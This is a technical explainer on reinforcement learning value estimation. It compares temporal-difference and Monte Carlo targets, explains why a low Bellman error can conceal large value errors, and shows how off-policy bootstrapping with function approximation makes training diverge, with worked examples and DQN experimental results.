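# Why the proxy objectives used in reinforcement learning can produce unintended consequences

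## The temporal-difference target and the solution it leads to

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent or learner, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and reaches a new state. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible on average. An algorithm usually cannot calculate that average exactly, so it optimises a proxy, a quantity that it can compute from samples and its own estimates. Even when the reward is correct, optimising the proxy can lead to wrong value estimates, unstable training or a worse policy.

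Before an algorithm can improve a policy, it usually has to estimate how good the current policy is. To do this, it estimates the value function V^π(s), the expected return from state s under the policy π. The return is the discounted sum of later rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. The natural objective to minimise is the value error, the distance between the estimate V and the true V^π, but no learner can compute it because V^π is unknown. Practical methods therefore fit V to a substitute target, and the choice of target determines which function the learner ends up with.

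### What the update holds fixed

Monte Carlo learning uses the return itself as the target. The learner lets an episode run to its end, adds up the rewards that followed each state, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum. In the notation of Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018), lightly simplified, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

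Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, starts from a recursion that the true value function satisfies: V^π(s) = E[r + γV^π(s′)], where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The learner knows neither the expectation nor V^π(s′). TD(0), the simplest version, replaces the expectation with one observed transition and replaces V^π(s′) with the current estimate:

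V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity r + γV(s′) is the TD target, and the whole bracket is the TD error, δ. Using an estimate as part of the target for another estimate is called bootstrapping.

In a large problem the learner cannot keep a separate number for every state, so V depends on a vector of parameters w, such as the weights of a neural network. The update then comes from a squared error, in three steps:

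1. Write the loss for one transition as ½[y − V_w(s)]², where y is the target.
2. Treat y as a constant and step down the gradient, which gives w ← w + α [y − V_w(s)] ∇V_w(s).
3. Substitute y = r + γV_w(s′).

The second step is exact for Monte Carlo learning, because the return G does not depend on w. The TD target does depend on w, through V_w(s′). Differentiating the whole expression would give w ← w + α δ [∇V_w(s) − γ∇V_w(s′)], and TD(0) leaves out the last term. For this reason researchers call its update a semi-gradient. (Keeping the term leads to methods that minimise a Bellman error directly, which have a different problem of their own.)

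The shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any loss. Nota and Thomas (2020) note this for the expected TD(0) update in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, where they also apply a simple test to a different algorithm: if a smooth update is the gradient of any function, its cross-derivatives must agree. TD(0) fails this test in a loop of three states, where state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1, with one table entry per state. The average update to V(1) is proportional to r₁ + γV(2) − V(1), so it changes at rate γ when V(2) changes. The average update to V(2) is proportional to r₂ + γV(3) − V(2), which does not contain V(1). The cross-derivatives are γ and 0, so no loss has this update as its gradient. With small steps the estimates still reach the correct values, but they spiral in, which plain gradient descent near a minimum never does.

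*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) describes each update as a steepest-descent step towards a target that moves whenever the parameters change. Showing whether the parameters converge, and to what, therefore requires a separate argument.

### From one step to the whole return

TD(0) looks one step ahead and Monte Carlo learning looks all the way to the end. An n-step return stops in between: it adds up n observed rewards and then bootstraps,

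G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step return is the TD target, and once n reaches the end of the episode, it is the full return. TD(λ) averages all the n-step returns, giving the n-step return the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and letting λ rise to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the two extremes with a drive home from the office. The "reward" is the number of minutes each leg takes, and there is no discounting. The last column below follows from their figures.

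| Point on the drive | Minutes so far | Predicted minutes to go | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Secondary road, behind a truck | 30 | 10 | +3 |
| Home street | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Home | 43 | 0 | |

At the highway exit the driver expected 15 more minutes and needed 23, so the Monte Carlo error is 8, the sum of the TD errors from there on (5 + 3 + 0). In general, as long as V does not change during the episode, the Monte Carlo error equals the sum of the TD errors from that point on, each discounted by γ per step. TD(0) uses only the first of these errors to correct the estimate at the exit, while TD(λ) also uses the later ones, multiplied by a further factor of λ per step. With λ = ½, the correction at the exit would be based on an error of 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 minutes. An algorithm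 can apply these corrections during the episode by keeping an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent visits to each state or feature, and multiplying each new TD error by it.

### Two answers from eight episodes

The choice of target affects the final estimates as well as the speed of learning. Monte Carlo and TD learning settle on different values even when both replay the same fixed set of data until their estimates stop changing. The standard illustration, also from Sutton and Barto, has two states, A and B, and eight undiscounted episodes. One episode starts in A, moves to B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B; six end with reward 1 and one with reward 0.

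Both methods put V(B) at 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B earned 1. Monte Carlo learning gives V(A) = 0, because the process visited A once and the return was 0, but TD learning gives V(A) = 0 + V(B) = 3/4, because the only observed transition from A went to B.

Both estimates are calculated correctly. Zero best fits the returns in the record, and it fits the single return from A perfectly. Three quarters is what A would be worth if the most likely Markov model of the data were exactly true. In a Markov model the future depends only on the present state, so a visit to B is worth the same however the process got there, and the seven episodes that never visited A count as evidence about A.

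Which estimate to prefer depends on whether that assumption holds. Suppose it does, and B gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. The Monte Carlo estimate of V(A) uses one outcome and has variance 3/16, while the TD estimate uses eight and has variance 3/128. Now suppose instead that B gives no reward when the process came through A, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 six times in seven. With a million episodes in the same proportions, the Monte Carlo estimate would stay at 0, which is correct, and the TD estimate would stay near 3/4. Correcting the TD estimate requires a better description of the state rather than more data. If the learner treats "B, reached from A" as a separate state, TD learning also gives 0, though it then has only one of the eight episodes to learn from.

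### The fixed point with linear features

When there are too many states for a table, the value function can be estimated as a weighted sum of features, V_w(s) = w₁x₁(s) + … + w_K x_K(s). In general, no choice of weights reproduces V^π exactly. With enough data, Monte Carlo learning finds the closest function the features can represent, ΠV^π, where Π is the least-squares projection that weights each state by how often the policy visits it.

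TD(0) goes elsewhere. Write T for the operation that turns an estimate into its expected TD targets, (TV)(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. The targets TV generally fall outside what the features can represent, so each round of learning amounts to computing the targets and projecting them back. The process comes to rest at the function that this round trip leaves unchanged:

V = ΠTV

This is the projected fixed point, or equivalently the point where the TD error is uncorrelated with every feature, so the average update is zero.

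The TD fixed point can lie far from the best fit, as an example with two states shows. A fair coin decides the next state at each step, each step out of state 1 earns a reward of 1, each step out of state 2 earns nothing, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 5.5 and 4.5. The learner has a single feature that equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so it must value state 2 at twice state 1. The best fit is 2.9 and 5.8, but the TD fixed point is about 1.05 and 2.11. The TD targets computed from those two fixed-point values are 2.42 and 1.42, and the best representable fit to these targets is again 1.05 and 2.11. Because the feature cannot represent the true values, the estimates come out too low, and the next targets are then computed from those low estimates. The root-mean-square error is 3.6, compared with 2.1 for the best fit.

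Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(λ) with linear features converges to such a fixed point with probability one, and they bounded the damage. For TD(0) the bound is

‖V_TD − V^π‖ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖

The double bars denote root-mean-square error over states, weighted by how often each state is visited. The right-hand side is a multiple of the smallest error the features allow. The proof uses two facts. Averaging over next states cannot increase this weighted error, so T multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ. Projecting cannot increase the distance either. Hence V_TD lies within γ‖V_TD − V^π‖ of the best fit ΠV^π. Adding the distance from the best fit to V^π, by the triangle inequality, and rearranging gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

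Adding the two distances is wasteful, because they are at right angles. In a footnote Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with an improvement, and for TD(0) it follows from Pythagoras's theorem: the squared error is at most γ² times itself plus the square of the smallest achievable error. The factor drops to 1/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 that is about 7.1 where the earlier factor was 100. For other values of λ the general forms of the two bounds give these factors, again at γ = 0.99:

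| λ | Triangle inequality | Pythagoras |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.09 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns give upper bounds for the same fixed point under the same conditions, so the only reason to quote the 100 is its simpler proof. In the two-state case above, the sharper factor is 2.3, but the actual ratio of errors was 1.7. If the features can represent V^π exactly, the right-hand side of the bound is zero and TD learning finds the true values for any λ.

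The convergence result requires a fixed policy, γ below 1, and linearly independent features. The Markov chain that the policy produces must be able to get from any state to any other, must not cycle with a fixed period, and must settle into one long-run distribution. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Most importantly, the learner must sample states by following the policy itself. The proof that T shrinks distances weights states by how often the policy visits them, and it fails under other weightings. This is how training can diverge in off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear estimator for which TD learning diverges even on-policy, though they call the example somewhat contrived. Because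 the error measure weights states by visits, the total error can be small even if the errors are large in states the policy rarely reaches.

### Why learners accept a biased target

Judging by the table, λ = 1 seems the best choice. In the shorter *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy asked whether a smaller λ ever makes sense. They pointed to many empirical reports, going back to Sutton's, that learning is often faster with λ below 1. The bound applies to the solution reached after unlimited data, but with limited data, noise in the target can matter more.

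A full return depends on every random reward and transition until the episode ends, while a TD target depends on only one of each. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the TD target's bias shrinks as V improves, and its variance stays low. That holds for a table of values in a Markov problem, but with linear features some of the bias never disappears, as the two-state case shows.

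TD learning reduces variance more when trajectories often pass through the same states. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a firm testing 100 designs of a web page, where few visitors click through to the checkout and few of those buy. A Monte Carlo estimate for one design uses only the sales from that design. A TD estimate multiplies the design's click rate by the checkout's sale rate, which is estimated from visitors to all 100 designs. If the design also affects what people do at the checkout, the TD estimate is biased, for the same reason as in the eight episodes. In a simulated chain with five states per layer and 120 steps, estimated from 2,000 trajectories, the mean squared error of TD was about five times smaller than that of Monte Carlo. For the difference in value between two starting states, it was up to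 100 times smaller, which is encouraging for control, where the learner mainly needs to rank its options. The benefit disappears when states are described in so much detail that trajectories hardly ever share one.

In a common account of the n-step return, which goes back to Kearns and Singh, a larger n reduces bias but increases variance. Each round of updates multiplies the inherited error by γⁿ and adds the noise of n observed rewards. At γ = 0.99, one-step targets remove 1% of the old error per round and 100-step targets remove 63%. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, point out that this account leaves out the noise in the bootstrapped values. Even if a learner starts from the true values, TD updates make its estimates worse because each update adds new randomness. For tables of values in which every state receives the same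 number of new trajectories per round, they proved that the long-run variance of n-step TD never exceeds that of Monte Carlo, for any n. For a fixed number of samples, several short updates also have no more variance than one long one. But the reduction in variance comes from averaging over different successor states whose errors are only weakly related, so there is none if every trajectory from a state leads to the same successor. TD still reduces variance in the eight-episode example only because B had eight visits and A had one.

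A Monte Carlo learner also cannot update until the episode ends, which slows learning when episodes are long and makes the method unusable when the task never ends. A temporal-difference learner can update during the episode. For example, a driver who left the office expecting a 30-minute trip, but has sat in traffic for 25 minutes and expects another 25, can raise the original estimate before arriving.

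TD learning also makes it easier to reuse data. A stored transition remains a valid sample of how the environment responds to an action even after the policy changes, so an algorithm that estimates action values can learn from the same transition many times, recomputing the target from its current estimates. (An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s.) A stored return, without some correction, describes only the policy that produced it. Deep reinforcement learning relies heavily on this reuse, called experience replay. However, the convergence theorem does not cover replayed data, because the data no longer match how often the current policy visits each state.

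## Why a small Bellman error can hide a wrong value function

Since TD(0) follows only part of a gradient, an obvious alternative is to pick a loss whose whole gradient the learner can follow. For action values, the Bellman error is

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy π takes in s′. The true value function Q^π makes ε zero for every state and action, and no other function does. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM), which Leemon Baird brought to temporal-difference learning in 1995, therefore adjusts Q to make the average of ε² as small as possible. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, count more stable convergence with function approximation among its advantages, though they add that it is often less efficient in practice.

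A small ε only loosely implies accurate values, even when the learner can measure ε exactly for every state and action. This limits how well BRM can substitute for minimising the value error.

### How errors cancel

Write Δ = Q − Q^π for the value error, and substitute Q = Q^π + Δ into the definition of ε. Because Q^π satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, its terms drop out:

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

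The Bellman error is the value error at the current state minus γ times the expected value error at the next state. If the estimates for both states are too high by similar amounts, the subtraction removes most of the error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) starts its case against the Bellman error from this identity.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. Suppose a second function's errors are +1 or −1 at random, and each state has a single successor. Half the time, a state and its successor have errors of the same sign, and the Bellman error has size 0.01. The other half, the signs are opposite and the size is 1.99. The average size is therefore 1, the same as for the first function, although the first function's errors are 100 times larger. If the second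 function's errors were ±1.99 instead, its average Bellman error would be 1.99, and a researcher who picked the function with the lower Bellman error would choose the one that is off by 100.

Applying the identity repeatedly gives the value error in terms of later Bellman errors:

Δ(s, a) = E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

Here ε₀, ε₁ and so on are the Bellman errors that the policy meets from (s, a) onwards. Small errors of the same sign therefore add up, while errors of alternating sign do not. The largest value error must lie in the range

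max|ε| / (1 + γ) ≤ max|Δ| ≤ max|ε| / (1 − γ)

and the same limits hold for averages weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action in the long run. At γ = 0.99 the value error is between about 0.5 and 100 times the Bellman error. A constant offset reaches the upper limit, and a loop of two states with errors of opposite sign reaches the lower one. One function's Bellman error would have to be about 200 times smaller than another's before these bounds alone could guarantee that it was the more accurate.

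### When a transition is missing from the data

The sum above runs over everything the policy will encounter. If the data leave out any of it, even a Bellman error of zero on the data doesn't guarantee accurate values. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, in which every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The dataset holds one transition, from s₀ to s₁. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, setting Q(s₀) = 99 and Q(s₁) = 100 gives a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on all the data. The error is also zero for any other Q(s₀), as long as Q(s₁) = Q(s₀)/γ. Conversely, setting Q(s₀) = 0 and Q(s₁) = −100 gives the correct value for s₀ but a Bellman error of 99.

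*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a slightly larger example, in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The policy being evaluated replaces the engine at high mileage, but the data contain only the other three state-action pairs. Setting the missing value 10 too high and solving the three remaining Bellman equations gives zero Bellman error on all the data, yet the three estimates are off by 7.36 to 9.00.

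Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses almost the same loss as BRM. For each recorded transition, both algorithms square the difference between Q(s, a) and the target, r + γQ(s′, a′). BRM adjusts both Q-values to reduce this squared difference. FQE adjusts only Q(s, a) and computes the target from a separate copy of Q, which it updates as training proceeds. FQE is therefore a batch relative of TD(0).

The difference between FQE and BRM matters most when s′ and a′ are not in the data. In the two-state example, suppose Q(s₁) starts at its correct value of 0 and Q(s₀) starts at 10. If the learner keeps a separate table entry for each, FQE lowers Q(s₀) to 0. BRM lowers Q(s₀) and raises Q(s₁) until they satisfy the Bellman equation, at about 4.95 and 5.00 respectively. The Bellman error is then zero, but Q(s₁) is no longer correct. If Q(s₁) had started at 10 instead, FQE would have moved Q(s₀) to 9.9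 and left it there, since nothing in the data corrects Q(s₁). FQE therefore needs a network that generalises well enough to give reasonable values to actions outside the data.

### The comparison on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these problems appear with ordinary neural networks and standard settings. For each of five robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, they took a fully trained policy to evaluate and collected datasets of a million transitions with increasingly noisy versions of that policy. At noise level 0.1, for example, the robot took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the policy's action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To find the true values, they reset the simulator to a given state and action and ran the policy from there.

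The results for Humanoid, a walking figure, are below. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is the mean absolute error divided by the policy's average true value (about 571).

| Noise in the data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (on-policy) | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
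| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 342.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 575.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At noise level 0.1, BRM's Bellman error was 260 times lower than FQE's, but its value error was 23 times higher. In the units of the reward, BRM had a root-mean-square Bellman error of about 0.7 and an average value error of about 390, compared with about 12 and 17 for FQE. BRM's value error was thus more than 500 times its Bellman error, far above the limit of 100, which applies only when the data cover what the policy will do.

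As the noise increased, BRM's Bellman error kept falling while its value error stayed high. Its estimates were usually closer to the value of the noisy policy that had collected the data than to the value of the policy being evaluated. On the noisiest datasets, BRM gave the same values even when Fujimoto and colleagues used it to evaluate a much weaker policy.

FQE had the lower value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. Its margin on two of them is somewhat overstated, because FQE diverged in several runs on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and the averages exclude those runs. FQE was also sometimes inaccurate. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its value error reached 0.40 at noise level 0.4. These failures weaken the evidence for FQE but not the evidence against the Bellman error, because BRM minimised that error and still got the values wrong.

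A second experiment ruled out missing data as an explanation. The networks trained on one complete 1,000-step episode from the policy itself, so no relevant transition was missing. On HalfCheetah, BRM had an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39, a value-to-Bellman error ratio of 57. FQE's ratio was 12. A network trained on Monte Carlo returns had the largest Bellman error of the three, 2.76, but the smallest value error, 2.75. Across the five tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.72 to 77, so cancellation alone can bring the ratio close to either end of its theoretical range in trained networks.

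BRM does much better on-policy. With a million transitions from the policy itself, its value error ranged from below 0.01 to 0.16, usually somewhat worse than FQE's but competitive. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore accept the Bellman error as a usable objective on-policy, where the upper bound applies, because reducing the average Bellman error lowers the largest possible value error. They still advise against using it to compare functions from different algorithms. Among functions trained with BRM, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 when both were measured on on-policy data. On data with noise level 0.1, the correlation ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so functions with a lower Bellman error tended to have a higher value error.

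FQE's training loss was no better a guide to accuracy. Each update can improve the estimates if the targets are accurate enough, but the size of the loss does not indicate whether the targets are that accurate.

Later work has mostly built on this finding, which *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) describes as well known. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) reports a related mismatch in a control problem, where success is measured by the return. As the discount factor increased, the Bellman error fell sharply relative to the size of the Q-values, but the return got worse. The absolute Bellman error grew, and the paper recommends it as the more reliable warning sign. The relative error can shrink even as the absolute error grows because a higher discount factor generally makes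 the Q-values larger.

### Random transitions and double sampling

The simulated robots move deterministically, so one recorded transition is enough to calculate the Bellman error exactly. In a random environment, ε contains an average over next states, and the learner has usually seen only one of them. The natural shortcut is to square the TD error of each observed transition and minimise the average. But if the state and action determine the reward, the expected result is

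E[δ²] = ε² + γ² Var[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves this for a closely related "soft" form of the Bellman equation. The extra term penalises a value function for giving different values to the possible next states, even if their true values do differ.

In an example from Sutton and Barto, each episode starts in state A, and a fair coin sends it to B or C without reward. B then ends the episode with a reward of 1, and C ends it with a reward of 0. Without discounting, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The Bellman error is zero everywhere for these values, but the TD error on leaving A is always +1/2 or −1/2, so the mean squared TD error over the two steps is 1/8. Changing B to 3/4 and C to 1/4 makes every TD error ±1/4 and halves the mean square to 1/16. An algorithm that minimises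 squared TD errors will therefore converge to these wrong values, even with a separate table entry for each state and unlimited data.

The trouble comes from the gradient of ε², which multiplies two averages over the next state: the average TD error and the average of its gradient. Using the same observed next state for both estimates the average of their product instead of the product of their averages. Baird solved this by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and using one in each factor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that this requires a simulator, since a log of past behaviour generally records only one outcome. TD(0) and FQE avoid the problem because they hold the target fixed during each update. Noise in the target still adds variance to the loss, but adjusting the weights cannot reduce that variance.

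Researchers have found several ways to avoid needing the second sample. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* multiplies each TD error by the output of a second function, the critic, and averages the products. Single transitions are enough because the inner average is not squared. The learner then seeks values that keep this average near zero for every critic in a chosen class. The drawback, according to *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), is that this is a minimax problem, which is generally non-convex with neural networks and so harder to optimise.

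*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) instead uses ordinary regression to estimate the expected TD target for each candidate Q-function. It tunes the regression on held-out data and uses the resulting Bellman error to choose between the candidates. Both approaches estimate ε better, but even an exact ε could hide value errors that cancel or that depend on transitions missing from the data.

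*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies a method from Yuan and colleagues to language models. The method adds up the errors over a whole response before squaring, and it needs only one sampled response per prompt. It suits language generation because the next state is just the existing text plus the chosen token, so the environment adds no randomness. Adding up the errors also changes what the objective measures. For a fixed policy without discounting, the sum equals the Monte Carlo error at the start of the response, so the objective resembles Monte Carlo learning.

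### States that look alike

Two independent samples would remove the bias only if the learner could return to the same state. But it often sees only a state's features, and different states can have the same features. Sutton and Barto argued that, in that case, no amount of data is enough to learn the Bellman error.

Suppose we change the coin example so that the toss happens before the episode begins, and A is really two states: A₁, which always leads to B, and A₂, which always leads to C. The learner cannot tell them apart and must give them the same value. It sees the same data as before: A, then B or C with equal probability, then a reward of 1 or 0. In the original version, values of 1/2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C have zero Bellman error. In the new version every transition is deterministic, so the Bellman error equals the TD error, and the values that minimise it are 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4.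 The two environments produce the same data, so the learner cannot tell from that data which set of values minimises the Bellman error in its own environment.

The size of the value error cannot be learned from the data either, but this problem is milder because the learner can still find the best estimate. An estimate of 1/2 for A is exactly right in the original version and off by 1/2 every time in the new one, where A₁ is worth 1 and A₂ is worth 0. In both versions, 1/2 is the best shared estimate, and Monte Carlo learning finds it. TD(0) also reaches 1/2, 1 and 0 in both, because its projected fixed point depends only on quantities that the learner can observe.

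Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, change the definition. Their "Bellman risk" conditions the expected target on the features the learner sees instead of the hidden state, which makes the risk learnable. They illustrate the difference with a corridor of k states that all look the same. From the start, the learner can step left and finish with a reward of 1, or step right into the corridor. Each step into or along the corridor gives a reward of −1, and leaving by the far end gives k. Going right therefore earns a total of 0, so going left is better.

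The learner has one estimate, v, for the whole corridor. Entering looks worth v − 1, so it will make the right choice only if v is below 2. With k = 10 and a policy that always goes right, the three objectives give these results:

| Objective | Best v for the corridor | Apparent value of entering | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | 5.5 | 4.5 | Right (wrong) |
| Bellman error | 10 | 9 | Right (wrong) |
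| Bellman risk | 1 | 0 | Left (correct) |

The Bellman error is smallest at v = 10. Each step within the corridor goes from v to v with a reward of −1, so its error is 1 whatever v is. Only the error at the exit depends on v, and it is zero at v = 10. The Bellman risk averages the exit with the nine other states, which gives v = 0.9(v − 1) + 0.1 × 10, or v = 1. This is the true value of the first corridor state, where the learner enters. TD(0) would also settle at v = 1 if it used a single table entry for the corridor.

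Eberhard and colleagues prove that the Bellman risk gives this entrance value whenever the learner always enters a group of look-alike states in the same way. With several entrances, the result is less certain. They describe one small environment in which no single shared value produces the best policy, because the value would have to be below zero for the decision in one state and above zero for the decision in another.

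## How off-policy bootstrapping makes training diverge

Because of these problems with the Bellman error, most practical algorithms keep the TD(0) update. It converges with linear features and on-policy data, but it can move the estimates further from the truth at every step when the data come from another policy.

### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this with a small example. In a simple version, state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has one weight, w, and one feature, which equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so its estimates are V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w. Setting w = 0 gives the true values, so any failure comes from the learning process rather than the feature.

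Suppose the learner updates only state 1. The TD error is

δ = 0 + γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

and TD(0) adds αδ to w. As van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, this moves any nonzero w away from zero whenever γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.99 and a step size α of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value.

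The estimates grow because each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate. If w starts at 1, the estimate for state 1 is 1 and the target is 1.98, so the error is 0.98. The update raises the estimate to 1.098 but also raises the target to about 2.17, so the error grows to 1.08. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

Updates to state 2 move w toward zero. The TD error there is γ · 2w − 2w = −0.02w, and multiplying by the feature value of 2 gives a change of −0.04αw. This is about 25 times smaller than the change from state 1, but a learner that follows the process makes it far more often, because it leaves state 1 once and then stays in state 2, where every update shrinks w by 0.4%.

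The correction also works if episodes are short. Suppose each step out of state 2 ends the episode with probability 0.1. The learner then updates state 2 ten times per episode on average, and the chance of ending also lowers the expected target. With a small step size, the updates to state 2 subtract about 4.4αw per episode, while the single update to state 1 adds 0.98αw.

Even if both states were updated equally often, the average change in the version without endings would still be positive for any γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, state 2 must receive about 96% of the updates before w starts to shrink. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) works through a dataset in which state 1 has 99% of the weight. The correct answer, w = 0, is still a fixed point of the update, but the learner moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

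### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. In the two-state example, removing any one of them stops the growth. With a separate table entry for each state, V(1) would settle at 0.99 times V(2), which may be wrong but stays bounded. With Monte Carlo returns, the target would always be zero, and each update to state 1 would shrink w by 10%. On-policy data would supply the missing updates to state 2.

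Baird published another example in 1995, with six states arranged in a star. Under the policy being evaluated, the five outer states all lead to the inner state, but the learner samples all six equally often. One shared weight counts once in each outer state's value and twice in the inner state's value, as w does above, and the weights grow without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that also bootstrapped with function approximation but learned successfully from its own current play.

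Training can still diverge with only two of the three ingredients when the estimator is nonlinear, although the survey says any two are safe together. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's nonlinear example diverges on-policy, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, cites another case in which on-policy training diverged.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote the three ingredients as factors in one formula. For small steps, an average update changes the action values by approximately

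ΔQ = α K D (TQ − Q)

TQ contains the bootstrapped targets, and D contains each state-action pair's share of the data. Each entry of K measures how far an update at one pair moves the estimate at another. In a table, an update changes only its own pair, so K is zero off the diagonal. In the two-state example, the entries of K for an update at state 1 are 1 for V(1) and 2 for V(2). D gives state 2 no weight, so no update at state 2 corrects the change in V(2).

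Achiam and colleagues also derived a condition under which every update brings the estimates closer to the correct values. At γ = 0.99, the combined effect of all other pairs on a given pair must be at most 1/199 of that pair's effect on itself, with each effect weighted by how often the pair producing it appears in the data. They call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that it can explain why linear TD learning usually works. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it does not mean that training will diverge.

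### How often deep Q-networks diverged

The best-known algorithm with all three ingredients is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s. DQN uses Q-learning, whose target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state, even if the data-collecting policy took a different action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DQN's experience replay is another source of off-policy data.

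In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often variants of DQN diverge. They ran each of 336 settings three times on each of 57 Atari games, for about 20 million frames per run. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit "soft divergence".

No run became unbounded, meaning that none produced a numerical overflow. But 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning targets went past 100, and the share depended strongly on the settings:

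| Q-learning setting | Runs with estimates beyond 100 |
|---|---|
| One-step targets | 94% |
| Ten-step targets | 21% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
| Uniform replay | 52% |
| Strongest prioritised replay | 77% |

Ten-step targets help because they rely less on bootstrapping, although they would not stop the growth in the two-state example. The bootstrapped value there would still be 2w, and only returns of 69 steps or more would discount it enough. Prioritised replay repeats transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy would produce. Van Hasselt and colleagues could partly offset this by giving the repeated transitions less weight in the update. Without that correction, up to 10% more runs exceeded the limit.

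The result for network size contradicted the researchers' prediction. They had expected a larger network to behave more like a table, with less interference between states. With double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another, about 10% of runs exceeded the limit at every network size. The share of double Q-learning runs exceeding the limit still rose from 2% to 23% under the strongest prioritisation.

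Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also inflates the targets, so the 61% figure does not measure the effect of the triad alone. A variant that reduced this overestimation but still bootstrapped from the network being trained exceeded the limit in 33% of runs.

In many runs the estimates passed a million and later came back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this in the two-state example by adding a second weight, u, so that V(s) = w(φ(s) + u), where φ(s) is the feature. As u grows, the ratio of V(2) to V(1) falls from 2 towards 1. Eventually γV(2) is less than V(1), and the updates to state 1 begin to lower the estimates. A flexible network's estimates may come back down in a similar way, but the Atari runs were too short to rule out unbounded growth later in training.

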